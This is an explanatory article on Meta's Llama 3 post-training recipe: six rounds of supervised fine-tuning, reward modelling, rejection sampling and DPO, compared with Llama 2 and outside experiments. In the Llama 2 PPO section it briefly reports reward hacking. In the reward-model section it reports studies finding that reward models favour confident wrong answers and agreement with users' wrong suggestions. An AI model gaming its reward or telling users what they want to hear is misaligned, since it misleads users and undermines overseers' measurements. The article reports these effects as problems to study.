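# How Meta post-trained Llama 3: six rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO

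## Post-training and the Llama 3 models

Llama 3 is a family of large language models that Meta released in April and July 2024, with weights that anyone can download under Meta's licence. Meta built the models in two stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Meta pre-trained the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), on 15.6 trillion pieces of text. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Meta also used it to add safety measures and abilities such as tool use. Meta's Llama Team described both stages in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which uses "post-training" to mean any training outside pre-training.

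### From text predictor to assistant

A pre-trained checkpoint, meaning the saved weights before any post-training, holds a great deal of knowledge but uses it only to continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) prints what Llama 3.1 405B produced before post-training when given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation starts with the right answer, George W. Bush, but goes on for a paragraph with text resembling scraps of web pages, mentioning the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a model of the same size post-trained with a recipe Lambert helped develop, produced two sentences giving Bush's name and his dates in office.

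A base model may not answer a direct question at all. The RLHF Book's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* gives an example in which the model might continue "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Researchers disagree about how much of a finished assistant's ability comes from post-training. Lambert starts from what he calls the elicitation view, that the base model already contains most of the ability and post-training draws it out. As evidence, he cites OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 after the institute redid the post-training and left most of the pre-training unchanged. An observation in the April launch post by Meta (2024) also supports this view. According to Meta, Llama 3 sometimes produced a correct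 line of reasoning on reasoning questions it struggled to answer, and training on human preference rankings taught it to select that line.

The paper *LIMA* (2023) makes a stronger claim, called the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that models learn nearly everything in pre-training, so a rather small set of examples is enough for post-training. Lambert rejects this, arguing that a few thousand examples can raise scores on chat-style evaluations but that the gains do not always carry over to harder capabilities. He also expects the elicitation view to hold only for light recipes, now that developers spend far more computation on post-training than they did in 2024. Llama 3 does not clearly support either side. Meta lists tool use as a feature of the post-trained 3.1 models and not of the base models, and tool use seems to be more than a change of style.

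### The vocabulary, with one example

Take the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and the response "The capital is Paris".

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In an invented example, a response of four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.324. Engineers instead use the *log-probability*, the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities, because the product over hundreds of tokens is too small to compute with easily. The log-probability in this example is −1.13. The closer it is to zero, the more likely the response.

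*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) raises the log-probability, token by token, of a response that somebody has judged worth copying. The loss, which training aims to reduce, is the negative log-probability of the response's tokens, excluding those of the prompt. If a training step raises the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.7, the loss on this example falls from 1.13 to 0.79. SFT needs a finished response to imitate, and it cannot use the information that some other response would have been worse.

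A *preference pair* consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. If the prompt asks for the capital of France, the chosen response might be "The capital is Paris" and the rejected one "France has many large cities". Developers can use a collection of such pairs to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Training a language model on judgements of this kind is broadly called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

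The model being trained is called the *policy*, written π. The term comes from reinforcement learning and describes the model as a source of responses, each with its own probability. The *reference model*, π₀, is a frozen copy used to measure how far the policy has moved. If the reference model assigns "The capital is Paris" a log-probability of −1.13 and the policy now assigns it −0.79, the policy has moved by 0.34 on that response.

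The RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* distinguishes a strict and a loose sense of *on-policy data*. In the strict sense, the current version of the policy must have generated the response, down to the last update. In the loose sense, also used in work on preference training, the response can come from the same edition of the model, such as the SFT checkpoint from which preference training starts. A response by a person or an unrelated model is off-policy in both senses. The loose sense matters most for Llama 3 because Meta collected its data in batches between training runs.

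In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in the RLHF literature when Meta built Llama 2, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats the process with the updated policy. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, optimising for its scores alone will lead the policy to produce text that the reward model overrates. RLHF systems therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference, so the reward becomes score − β × (log π − log π₀), where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.01, the penalty in the Paris example is 0.01 × 0.34, or about 0.003. That is negligible for one short response, but the penalty adds up over long responses containing many tokens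 that are likely under the policy and unlikely under the reference. The difference in log-probabilities, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

Meta chose Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) for the July 2024 models. DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without sampling during training or a reward model in the loss.

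### The recipe Meta inherited from Llama 2

The usual order of these steps comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes SFT first, then training a reward model, then PPO against that reward model. OpenAI's labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Meta used the same methods for Llama 2-Chat a year later, but it ran several rounds of training and added PPO only near the end.

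In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report that they began SFT with public instruction data, then set aside millions of third-party examples in favour of a much smaller set that their own vendors wrote. They stopped at 27,540 examples. In a small manual check, they compared 180 of these with samples from the fine-tuned model and found that the model's responses were often as good as the human ones, so they moved annotation effort from writing responses to comparing them. If the model already writes about as well as the annotators, their time is better spent choosing between its outputs.

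Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches, eventually about 1.4 million in all. An annotator wrote a prompt, saw two responses from different variants of the model, picked one and recorded how strong the preference was. Meta used these data to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two aims sometimes conflict. As the chat model improved, its responses differed more from those the reward models were trained on, and the reward models' accuracy on the new responses could drop quickly. Meta therefore collected comparisons from the latest models before each new round of tuning.

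Meta trained a new chat model each time its reward models improved, labelling the versions RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4, it used only *rejection sampling*. It drew several responses to each prompt from the most recent model, kept the one with the highest reward score, and fine-tuned on the selected responses much as in SFT. Only the 70B model generated these samples, and the smaller Llama 2 models trained on its selected responses. Each version started from the base model rather than the previous version, so improvements carried over through the data and the reward models.

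Through V3, each version learned only from samples generated by the version before it, and some skills declined. V3, for example, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then mixed in the best samples from all earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues write that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but they give no figures. They had noticed the decline by reading outputs.

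After V4, Meta added PPO, starting from the rejection-sampled checkpoint. Touvron and colleagues describe rejection sampling as offering breadth, because it samples many responses per prompt, all from the initial policy. They describe PPO as offering depth, because it samples one response per prompt from a policy that already includes the previous update, which makes its data strictly on-policy. They add that repeating the whole loop reduces this difference, since each new version gives rejection sampling a fresh policy to sample from. This is an early hint of how a recipe could work without PPO, though the Llama 2 paper does not test the idea.

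In the PPO stage, the reward came from the safety model if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score fell below 0.15, and from the helpfulness model otherwise. Meta set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the larger ones. It found that the penalty made training more stable and reduced reward hacking, where the reward score rises while human ratings stay low. Runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations, which took between 18 and 37 hours for the 70B model at about 330 seconds per iteration. The software that split the model across machines for training slowed generation by a factor of about 20, until the engineers gathered the weights on each machine before sampling.

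Llama 2-Chat overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3 according to Meta's own reward models, but it was trained to raise those scores. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead was smaller, though the final version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Human raters preferred the 70B model in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, which leaves about 32.5% for ChatGPT and makes the two roughly equal. The human evaluation included no coding or reasoning prompts, and both areas became priorities for Llama 3.

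### Two releases under one name

Meta published Llama 3 in two batches. Each size came both as a base model and as a post-trained "Instruct" model.

| Release | Sizes | Languages | Context window | Tool use (Instruct models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, April 2024 | 8B, 70B | intended for English | about 8,000 tokens | no |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | at least eight | 128,000 tokens | yes |

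The context window is the amount of text that the model can take in at once.

Meta post-trained the two batches differently. In April, it said it had combined SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO, but did not explain how it divided the work between PPO and DPO. *Llama 3*, a commentary in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, pointed out that DPO was the only addition to the Llama 2 methods and attributed most of the improvement to cleaner data. Meta more modestly attributed "some of" its biggest gains in quality to careful curation and repeated checks of the annotations, and also credited PPO and DPO with large improvements in reasoning and coding.

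By July, Meta had dropped PPO. Its *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) lists SFT, rejection sampling and DPO, repeated over several rounds, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the number of rounds as six. That paper uses "Llama 3" throughout for brevity, but all its results are for the 3.1 models, so the six rounds and the benchmark scores can't be assumed to apply to the April releases, even where the parameter counts match.

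Unless otherwise noted, the paper's description of the modelling procedure, including settings such as learning rates, applies to the 405B model. Meta used this model to improve the smaller 8B and 70B models during post-training. In early coding experiments, the smaller models improved significantly when trained on data generated by a larger model, but training the 405B model on its own output did not help and could even make it worse.

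## What one round consists of and what passes to the next

A round starts with people comparing responses and ends with new models, whose responses people compare in the next round. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes each step separately, so the example below follows a single prompt through all of them. The prompt is invented, but the steps are the ones Meta used.

### One prompt through a round

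Suppose an annotator asks why the sky is blue, in terms a ten-year-old would understand. Two of the several models Meta has deployed from the previous round respond. One explains the colour with a story about marbles, and the other gives a correct but dry paragraph on wavelengths. The annotator rates the marble story "better" and may then improve it further by editing it.

Meta first uses the comparison to train the reward model. In each round, it trains this model from the pre-trained checkpoint on all the preference data collected so far, leaving out pairs in which the annotator saw little difference.

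Rejection sampling then uses the prompt without the two responses. The best model from the previous round, or the best one at the relevant skill, typically generates 10 to 30 new responses, and the reward model selects one. The annotator's preferred response may not be among them, so the next model may learn to imitate a response that no person has read.

For SFT, Meta fine-tunes the pre-trained model on a mix of the selected responses, synthetic data and small amounts of human-curated data. Its largest models were trained for 8,500 to 9,000 steps, which Meta found worked well across rounds. Meta then uses DPO to train the resulting model on the latest preference pairs, including the original one about the sky. The annotator's one judgement has now influenced the reward model, the choice of an SFT response and the DPO update.

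At each stage Meta also trains several versions of the model with different data or settings and averages their weights. After the round, it deploys several models that can differ in data mix and training recipe, so that annotators see more varied responses. The next round begins with the annotators' comparisons of those responses.

### What passes to the next round

Each round seems to start again from the pre-trained checkpoint, since Meta writes that SFT fine-tunes "the pre-trained language model". On this reading, the chat model from round three supplies responses for round four but not its starting weights. Meta never says outright that it doesn't reuse the old weights, and its passage on code describes each round of fine-tuning as building on the previous one. However, that passage attributes the improvement to better synthetic data from a better model.

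| Product of a round | Role in the next round | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | All go into the new reward model, but DPO uses only the latest batches | Meta's statement |
| Best chat models | They respond to annotators, write candidates for rejection sampling and generate synthetic data | Meta's statement |
| SFT examples | Meta may reuse some of them | Unknown |
| Chat model weights | None, because SFT restarts from the pre-trained checkpoint | Reading of the text |
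| Reward model weights | None, because training restarts from the pre-trained checkpoint | Reading of the text |

The pre-trained checkpoint may have changed between rounds, because Meta began collecting annotations before pre-training had ended. Any round that took place during pre-training must have started from an unfinished checkpoint. To collect non-English data until pre-training was complete, annotators used a multilingual expert, which Meta had branched off the pre-training run, trained further on a mix with 90% multilingual tokens, and post-trained. Meta also branched off a code expert, which it used to help collect code annotations through the later rounds and to generate candidate responses for rejection sampling on coding prompts.

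Restarting matters because weights can carry unintended traits from one round to the next. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen3 model a trait such as superstitious optimism, then ran cycles of DPO with the latest model's responses marked as chosen and the initial model's as rejected. The trait often grew, in some runs to an extreme, when training continued from the previous cycle's weights, but it mostly did not grow when every cycle restarted from the initial model. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and the growth stopped after the second cycle.

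Training data can also pass habits from one round to the next. In the SFT experiments by Roe and colleagues, which also restarted each time, a trait could persist for at least 20 cycles through the training examples alone. In a milder case, Meta's data in the early rounds, most of it written by models, contained too many emojis and exclamation marks, so the team wrote rules to remove or modify such examples. The amount of drift at Meta can't be compared with that in the Qwen3 experiments, because those were set up so that the preferences favoured the newest model, whereas Meta's annotators could reject a habit they disliked.

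A restart probably also protected the reference model from errors learned in earlier rounds. In a common form of iterative DPO, the policy from one round becomes the reference for the next. If that policy has learned errors from noisy preferences, they enter the next round's objective and can grow, according to the analysis in *TPMM-DPO* (2026). Meta does not specify its reference model, but if it used each round's new SFT model, as is usual with DPO, these errors could not carry over through the weights.

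In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used a compromise in which they continued from the last round's weights but kept the original SFT model as the reference throughout. They saw no loss of performance from not restarting, and it halved their training time. They tested only three rounds on an 8B model, so their result doesn't show whether Meta needed to restart over six rounds.

### How a round differs from similar loops

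Each new round is defined by new data and can include several epochs, or passes over a fixed dataset. For example, Meta's final SFT mix repeats some high-quality sources for several epochs within a single round.

Rounds also differ from online reinforcement learning such as PPO, where the policy generates new responses after each update. In a Llama 3 round, earlier models write the responses before SFT or DPO begins, and the policy being trained contributes its own only in the next round. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) calls this kind of large-batch training "iterative RLHF" and contrasts it with sequential online learning, where the policy changes after every comparison.

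Much of Llama 3's loop resembles self-training, in which a model learns from a filtered set of its own outputs, but each round also added outside information in the form of new human comparisons. As the model improved, Meta made the prompts more complex and aimed them at areas where it lagged. For code, Meta added feedback from running the programs, because the 405B model had not improved when trained on its own unverified code data.

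The procedure also changed between rounds. In later rounds, Meta gave the model system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) during rejection sampling to control tone and format. For multilingual prompts, it chose the sampling temperature, which controls how much responses vary, at random between 0.2 and 1 in early rounds and fixed it at 0.6 in the last. Because of these changes, even a score for each round would not isolate the effect of repetition.

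### Why six?

Meta does not explain why it used six rounds. In Interconnects, Lambert suggests two practical reasons for using several: annotation companies deliver data in batches, and smaller training runs let a lab check whether it is on track before all the data have arrived. He counts five rounds for Llama 2 and four for Nemotron, Nvidia's 340B model, after two initial rounds of SFT. He does not know whether there is a limit to the number of rounds.

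The organisation of the work may have mattered too. Lambert quotes a member of the Llama 3 post-training team who said that a simple loop let people work on coding, mathematics and other areas in parallel and feed their data into the same process. Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for Llama 2 and Llama 3, told the podcast Latent Space that when his team built Llama 2, nobody had published details of how often to retrain. Meta seems more likely to have run six rounds because of a delivery schedule and a release date than because it found six to be optimal, though this is a guess.

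Experiments outside Meta show that repetition can help. Dong and colleagues started from the April Llama 3 8B base model, ran their own SFT, and then did three iterations of DPO with 20,000 prompts each. In each iteration, the current model wrote 16 responses per prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the model on that pair. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with a baseline's and the win rate is corrected for length. The SFT model scored 10.2%, DPO on a fixed dataset raised this to 22.5%, and iterative DPO raised it to 31.3%. Meta's own April 8B Instruct model scored 22.9%.

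The gains were much smaller outside chat. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the iterative model scored 80.7%, against 79.8% for ordinary DPO. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, it scored slightly below the SFT model (64.6% against 65.2%). The iterative model also trained both on its own responses and in several stages, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. Dong and colleagues don't give scores for each iteration, so their results can't show when the improvement slows down.

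They also found that iteration amplified their reward model's bias towards long responses. Penalising length cut the average response length on one test from 656 to 382 and raised the AlpacaEval score to 38.1%, but lowered the score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, from 29.1 to 22.1. Their reward model stayed the same, whereas Meta retrained its own on new comparisons. Retraining should help to correct such errors, provided the annotators do not share the bias.

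Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, looked for the point where further rounds of post-training stop helping. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on the models' own responses to commonsense, mathematics and coding problems, using known answers to tell right responses from wrong ones. They tried repeated SFT, repeated DPO and alternating between the two. Accuracy generally rose at first, then levelled off or dipped slightly after four or five iterations. Alternating them raised Llama 3 8B's GSM8K score from 66.4% to a best of 73.3%.

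Wu and colleagues then found that the Mistral model from the first iteration, given up to 64 attempts, could already solve nearly all the problems that later versions newly got right on their first try. The later iterations had mostly taught the model to select answers it could already produce, which fits the elicitation view of post-training. Its solutions also became less varied. The versions trained on GSM8K with repeated SFT or the alternating method got worse at algebra problems from a different benchmark. Repeated DPO improved the overall algebra score but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest problems.

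Later work finds a similar pattern, in which early rounds help most and later ones can do harm. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes up to six rounds of DPO on a model that puts another model's internal activations into words. Most of the gain came in the first few rounds, while repetition within the outputs kept growing, so the researchers chose a checkpoint by its validation score rather than using the last one. In *BideDPO* (2025), on image generation, results peaked at the third iteration and fell slightly at the fourth. The suggested cause is that the model was learning the quirks of its own automated data and scoring.

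*POET* (2025) may offer the most useful clue, although it too concerns image generation. Models that rewrite prompts for image generators improved for six rounds, then image quality declined. The dataset had about 60,000 examples and each round used 10,000, so the seventh round was the first to reuse data. The match with Meta's six rounds is a coincidence. Wu and colleagues also reused the same problems in every iteration. If loops stall mainly because they run out of new information, Llama 3 could have kept improving for longer than these models did, since Meta kept adding human comparisons and harder prompts. None of these experiments tests that at anything close to Meta's scale.

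### What Meta has not disclosed about the rounds

Several facts that would help to answer these questions are missing from Meta's account:

- The dates of the rounds. Scialom said that the training run started in January, and the paper is dated 23 July 2024. Any round that used the final 405B checkpoint therefore had to fit into whatever remained of those seven months after pre-training.
- The amount of data in each round. Meta gives the shares of different kinds of preference data but no total, whereas the Llama 2 paper by Touvron and colleagues gave both a total and the volume of each batch. Lambert estimates that Meta spent at least $10–20 million on preference data, but he bases this on the Llama 2 figures and rumours.
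- The scores after each round. For Llama 2, Meta charted the progress of successive versions.
- The checkpoint from which each round started, and whether Meta kept SFT examples from earlier rounds.
- The test for the "best performing" model, which decided who wrote the next round's responses.
- Whether the 8B and 70B models went through all six rounds themselves or joined later with data from the 405B model.

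The biggest omission is the model's scores after each round. Without them, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the sixth round noticeably improved the model or whether most of the gain had come by the third.

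## Human preference data and the reward model

Human annotators mainly compared responses that models had written, and wrote few of the responses that Llama 3 learned to imitate. Thomas Scialom, whom Lambert quotes in Interconnects, said he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences rather than on more written instructions, because RLHF costs less and generally gives better performance. The reward model learns from the annotators' comparisons to score responses that nobody has compared.

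### How annotators compared responses

Annotators held conversations with the deployed models, usually over several turns. At each turn, two different models (one might be better at code, for example) responded to the annotator's message, and the annotator chose the response they preferred. Meta later split each conversation into one example per turn, keeping the earlier turns as context. For tool use, annotators judged individual messages instead.

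Annotators rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other, with no option for a tie. They could then improve the chosen response by editing it directly or telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore have three responses, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected. Meta doesn't give the share of prompts with an edited response.

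As models get better, comparisons between their responses tend to become less informative. During Llama 2's development, the share of pairs in which annotators rated one response "negligibly better" or were unsure rose sharply from batch to batch, because both responses were increasingly good. Making the prompts harder after each round, as Meta did for Llama 3, should slow this trend. Meta also checked the quality of the annotations and gave the annotators feedback.

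| Type of data | Share of comparisons | Tokens in prompt | Tokens in response | Tokens per example | Turns per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 36.4 | 271.2 | 1,000.4 | 4.1 |
| Coding | 6.93% | 113.8 | 462.9 | 1,621.0 | 3.2 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 46.6 | 129.9 | 707.7 | 1.6 |
| Multilingual | 5.19% | 77.1 | 420.9 | 1,299.4 | 1.8 |
| All | 100% | 44.5 | 284.0 | 1,041.6 | 3.8 |

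All figures except the shares are averages. General English includes knowledge questions and precise instruction-following. Coding was a priority for Llama 3, but only about one in fourteen comparisons involved it, so the reward model learned mostly from ordinary conversation.

In Meta's Llama 2 data, prompts averaged 31.4 tokens and responses averaged 234.1. Both are longer in the Llama 3 data, which Meta takes as a sign that it trained Llama 3 on more complex tasks. That is plausible for the prompts, but the responses may also be longer because earlier rounds had taught the models to write at length.

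### Which comparisons Meta kept

Meta trained the reward model only on pairs in which the chosen response was rated "significantly better" or "better" than the rejected one, and applied the same filter to the DPO data.

Results from Llama 2 suggest why. On Meta's own test pairs, the final helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotator 80.7% of the time when one response was significantly better, 67.5% when it was better, 60.9% when it was slightly better and 54.7% in the lowest category, where chance would give 50%. People also agreed with each other less often on similar responses, so many of those labels are probably close to noise.

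Nvidia measured disagreement between annotators more directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which usually three to five people judged each pair. Agreement among the raw judgements was 0.489, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping the three most similar judgements for each pair, and dropping the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, raised it to 0.843. Also removing pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Much of the increase is automatic, since these steps remove disagreements. But the low starting figure shows how noisy a single judgement can be, which matters for Meta because its filter relies on how strongly an annotator said they preferred a response. Meta doesn't report how often its annotators agreed.

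Meta's filter removed most examples of close calls from the reward model's training data, which probably made the model worse at ranking similar responses. Rejection sampling requires such rankings, because the candidates typically all come from one model and many will be similar. The edited responses may partly compensate, since an edited response can differ from the original by only a sentence.

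### The loss, and the margin Meta dropped

Call the reward model's score for a response *r*. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(*r* of the chosen response − *r* of the rejected response)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, σ of the score difference is the probability that a person prefers the first response.

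If the marble story scores 1.2 and the dry paragraph on wavelengths scores 0.4, the difference of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that the annotator prefers the story, and the loss is 0.37. Swapping the scores would raise the loss to 1.17. Adding 5 to both scores would change nothing, because only the difference enters the loss. The loss therefore doesn't train the model to make scores comparable between prompts.

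For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the difference between the scores before applying σ. With a margin of 1, the difference in the example falls from 0.8 to −0.2 and the loss rises to 0.80, even though the model has ranked the responses correctly. The scores would have to differ by 1.8 to bring the loss back to 0.37. Meta made the margin depend on the annotator's rating so that clearer preferences would produce larger differences. In one version, the margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest rating.

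Margins raised average accuracy on Llama 2's helpfulness test only slightly, from 62.5% without a margin to 63.0% with small margins and 62.9% with large ones. The large margins helped most on pairs whose responses clearly differed, but slightly lowered accuracy on the most similar pairs. They also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which Meta noted could cause trouble for algorithms such as PPO that are sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

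Meta removed the margin for Llama 3, saying that its benefit had diminished as the data grew. The filter had also limited the margin's role, because it left only two ratings to distinguish, "significantly better" and "better."

Nvidia's experiments suggest that the margin may not help much even with little data. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on 6,766 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The models trained with the plain loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5. Multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference, so that a strong preference counts up to three times as much as a slight one, raised the score to 92.7. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the plain, margin and multiplied losses gave scores of 92.7, 93.0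 and 93.7. The strength ratings seem to carry useful information, but multiplying the loss by them used it better than adding a margin did.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers have to choose margins by hand, with no model of how people assign the ratings. Their method instead learns from the data how large a score difference each rating corresponds to. With Llama 3.1 8B and Nvidia's data, it made 282 errors on RewardBench, against 433 for the plain loss. They also report that the average size of an error fell from 3.8 to 0.5, but this comparison is weaker because the two methods may score on different scales. Compared with the margin loss, their method scored higher on RewardBench (84.3% to 80.2%) but slightly lower on RM-Bench, another benchmark. These experiments also trained on slight preferences, which Meta filtered out, so they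 don't show how much Meta would have gained.

### Several responses in one row

Meta put each prompt in a single row of training data, followed by its two or three responses in random order. Normally, each response gets its own row, with the prompt repeated.

Most of the saving comes from long conversations. The average example has 1,042 tokens, with 284 in the response and about 758 in the prompt and earlier turns. Two responses in separate rows would take about 2,083 tokens, while a combined row would take about 1,326, or 36% fewer. Adding an edited response raises the saving to nearly half. These are rough estimates from Meta's averages, but they show why packing was attractive for a model of this size.

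Packing several responses into one row can change what their scores depend on. In a separate row, the reward model scores a response using only the prompt and that response. In a combined row, a language model normally processes each response along with everything before it, so the second response's score can depend on the first. Meta doesn't say whether it blocked this, but it calls the method an approximation to separate rows and reports no loss of accuracy in its tests. The responses must be shuffled because, if the edited response always came first, the model could learn to reward the position and ignore the text.

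*You Only Judge Once* (2026) uses a similar layout to score several responses in one pass, for prompts that may include images or video. It treats the responses' influence on each other as an advantage, since the model can compare them directly. The same layout could be a problem if Meta trained on rows of two or three responses and then scored candidates one at a time. Meta does not describe how it arranged the candidates for scoring.

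### Why old comparisons stay in use

Meta runs DPO mainly on the latest comparisons because recent responses are closer to what the current policy produces. It trains each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far that pass the filter, but doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that a reward model has to recognise a good response whichever model wrote it, and an old comparison of two mediocre responses is still evidence of what people prefer.

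Llama 2's reward models were still improving with more data after 14 weekly batches. Meta had also mixed in public comparisons of other models' responses without seeing any harm. Llama 2's batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, and the last three contained 45% of the total. If Llama 3's batches grew in a similar way, the full dataset was still weighted towards responses from recent models.

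Keeping all the preference data has risks. Lambert writes in Interconnects that his former team at Hugging Face tried and failed to reuse preference data collected for one model on another, though the dataset was small. Quality can also matter more than volume, so keeping everything works only if the early annotations were good. According to Wang and colleagues, Llama 3 70B reward models trained on several older public datasets scored no higher than 60% on a hard part of RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, while one trained on Nvidia's newer HelpSteer2 scored above 80%.

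Meta used the reward model's scores to select responses in rejection sampling and to help filter the training data, but not in the DPO loss. A systematic error in the reward model would therefore reach Llama 3 mainly through the SFT examples.

### What reward models get wrong

Meta has published no accuracy or bias figures for the Llama 3 reward model, so the evidence comes from studies of other reward models. The best-known problem is a preference for long responses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models based on the original 7B Llama on three preference datasets. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. Rejection sampling also uses a reward model to choose among responses to the same prompt.

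They then ran PPO against these reward models. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared responses of similar length. On a dialogue dataset 27% remained, and on technical questions 53%. They also tried replacing the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, PPO with this formula beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO, although the judges were language models that may have favoured length themselves.

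Newer reward models have less of this bias towards long answers, and some favour short ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including two built on Llama 3.1 8B. They paired incorrect answers to school mathematics problems with correct ones that were either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. An older model favoured the padded answers, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to prefer a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. When the models ranked 64 responses to each chat prompt in a set, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.10 in absolute value. The models and prompts differ too much from those of 2023 for an exact comparison, but the drop is large.

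Other faults have persisted. All five models preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred responses that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise got right. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by removing a single direction from the model's internal activations. This method did not work for the bias towards agreeing with the user, because it also made the models less likely to agree when the user was right.

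*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so even a perfect reward model's scores may correlate positively with length.

Meta's edited responses could in principle help the reward model learn what makes one response better than another, because they often share most of their content with the originals. But if annotators usually improve a response by adding to it, the reward model will learn that longer is better. The effect depends on what the annotators changed, and Meta gives neither the length of the edited responses nor examples of them.

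Filtering by strength of preference removes noise but not tastes the annotators share, and it could make length bias worse. Singhal and colleagues found that the pairs their reward models learned most easily were mostly those where the longer response had won. If annotators' strong preferences follow the same pattern, Meta's filter will have kept more of these pairs. When the two responses to a prompt come from different models and one model wins most of the time, the reward model can also learn to reward that model's style. Fein and colleagues found weak correlations between reward scores and the styles of particular language models, typically about 0.1 but in some cases 0.2 to 0.4.

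More direct remedies had mixed results in experiments by Singhal and colleagues. Balancing the data by length almost eliminated the correlation on the technical questions but cut accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, and on the dialogue data the correlation barely changed. They had more success adding artificial pairs that ranked a rejected response to the right prompt above a good response to an unrelated one. On WebGPT, this reduced the correlation from 0.72 to 0.35 and raised accuracy from 61.5% to 62.5%.

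## Rejection sampling and the fine-tuning data

In rejection sampling, Meta uses the reward model to choose which responses the next Llama 3 model learns to imitate. Meta samples several responses to each of the annotators' prompts, typically between 10 and 30, and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The responses come from the previous round's best chat model or the best one at a particular skill.

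Lambert says the simplest way to start is to reuse the prompts from an earlier SFT stage, but warns that this can cause some overfitting. Meta's annotators write new prompts in every round, which should reduce that risk. However, the reward model has often already trained on two other responses to the same prompt.

### The statistical method of the same name

Meta's rejection sampling draws a fixed number of candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Many papers call this best-of-N sampling. In statistics, rejection sampling is a different method, for sampling from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. A program draws a candidate from an easier distribution and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much likelier the candidate is under the target distribution than under the easier one. It repeats this until it has enough samples, so the number of draws varies.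 The accepted samples follow the target distribution exactly.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, show how the two are related. They aim to sample from the distribution that maximises reward minus a KL penalty with weight β. To do this, they accept a response with score *r* with probability e^((*r* − *r*max)/β), where *r*max is the highest score among the remaining candidates. If the best candidate scores 2 and another scores 1, the weaker response has a 13.5% chance of acceptance with β at 0.5, the value they mostly used. With β at 0.1, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. As β approaches zero, the procedure keeps only the best response, as Meta's method does.

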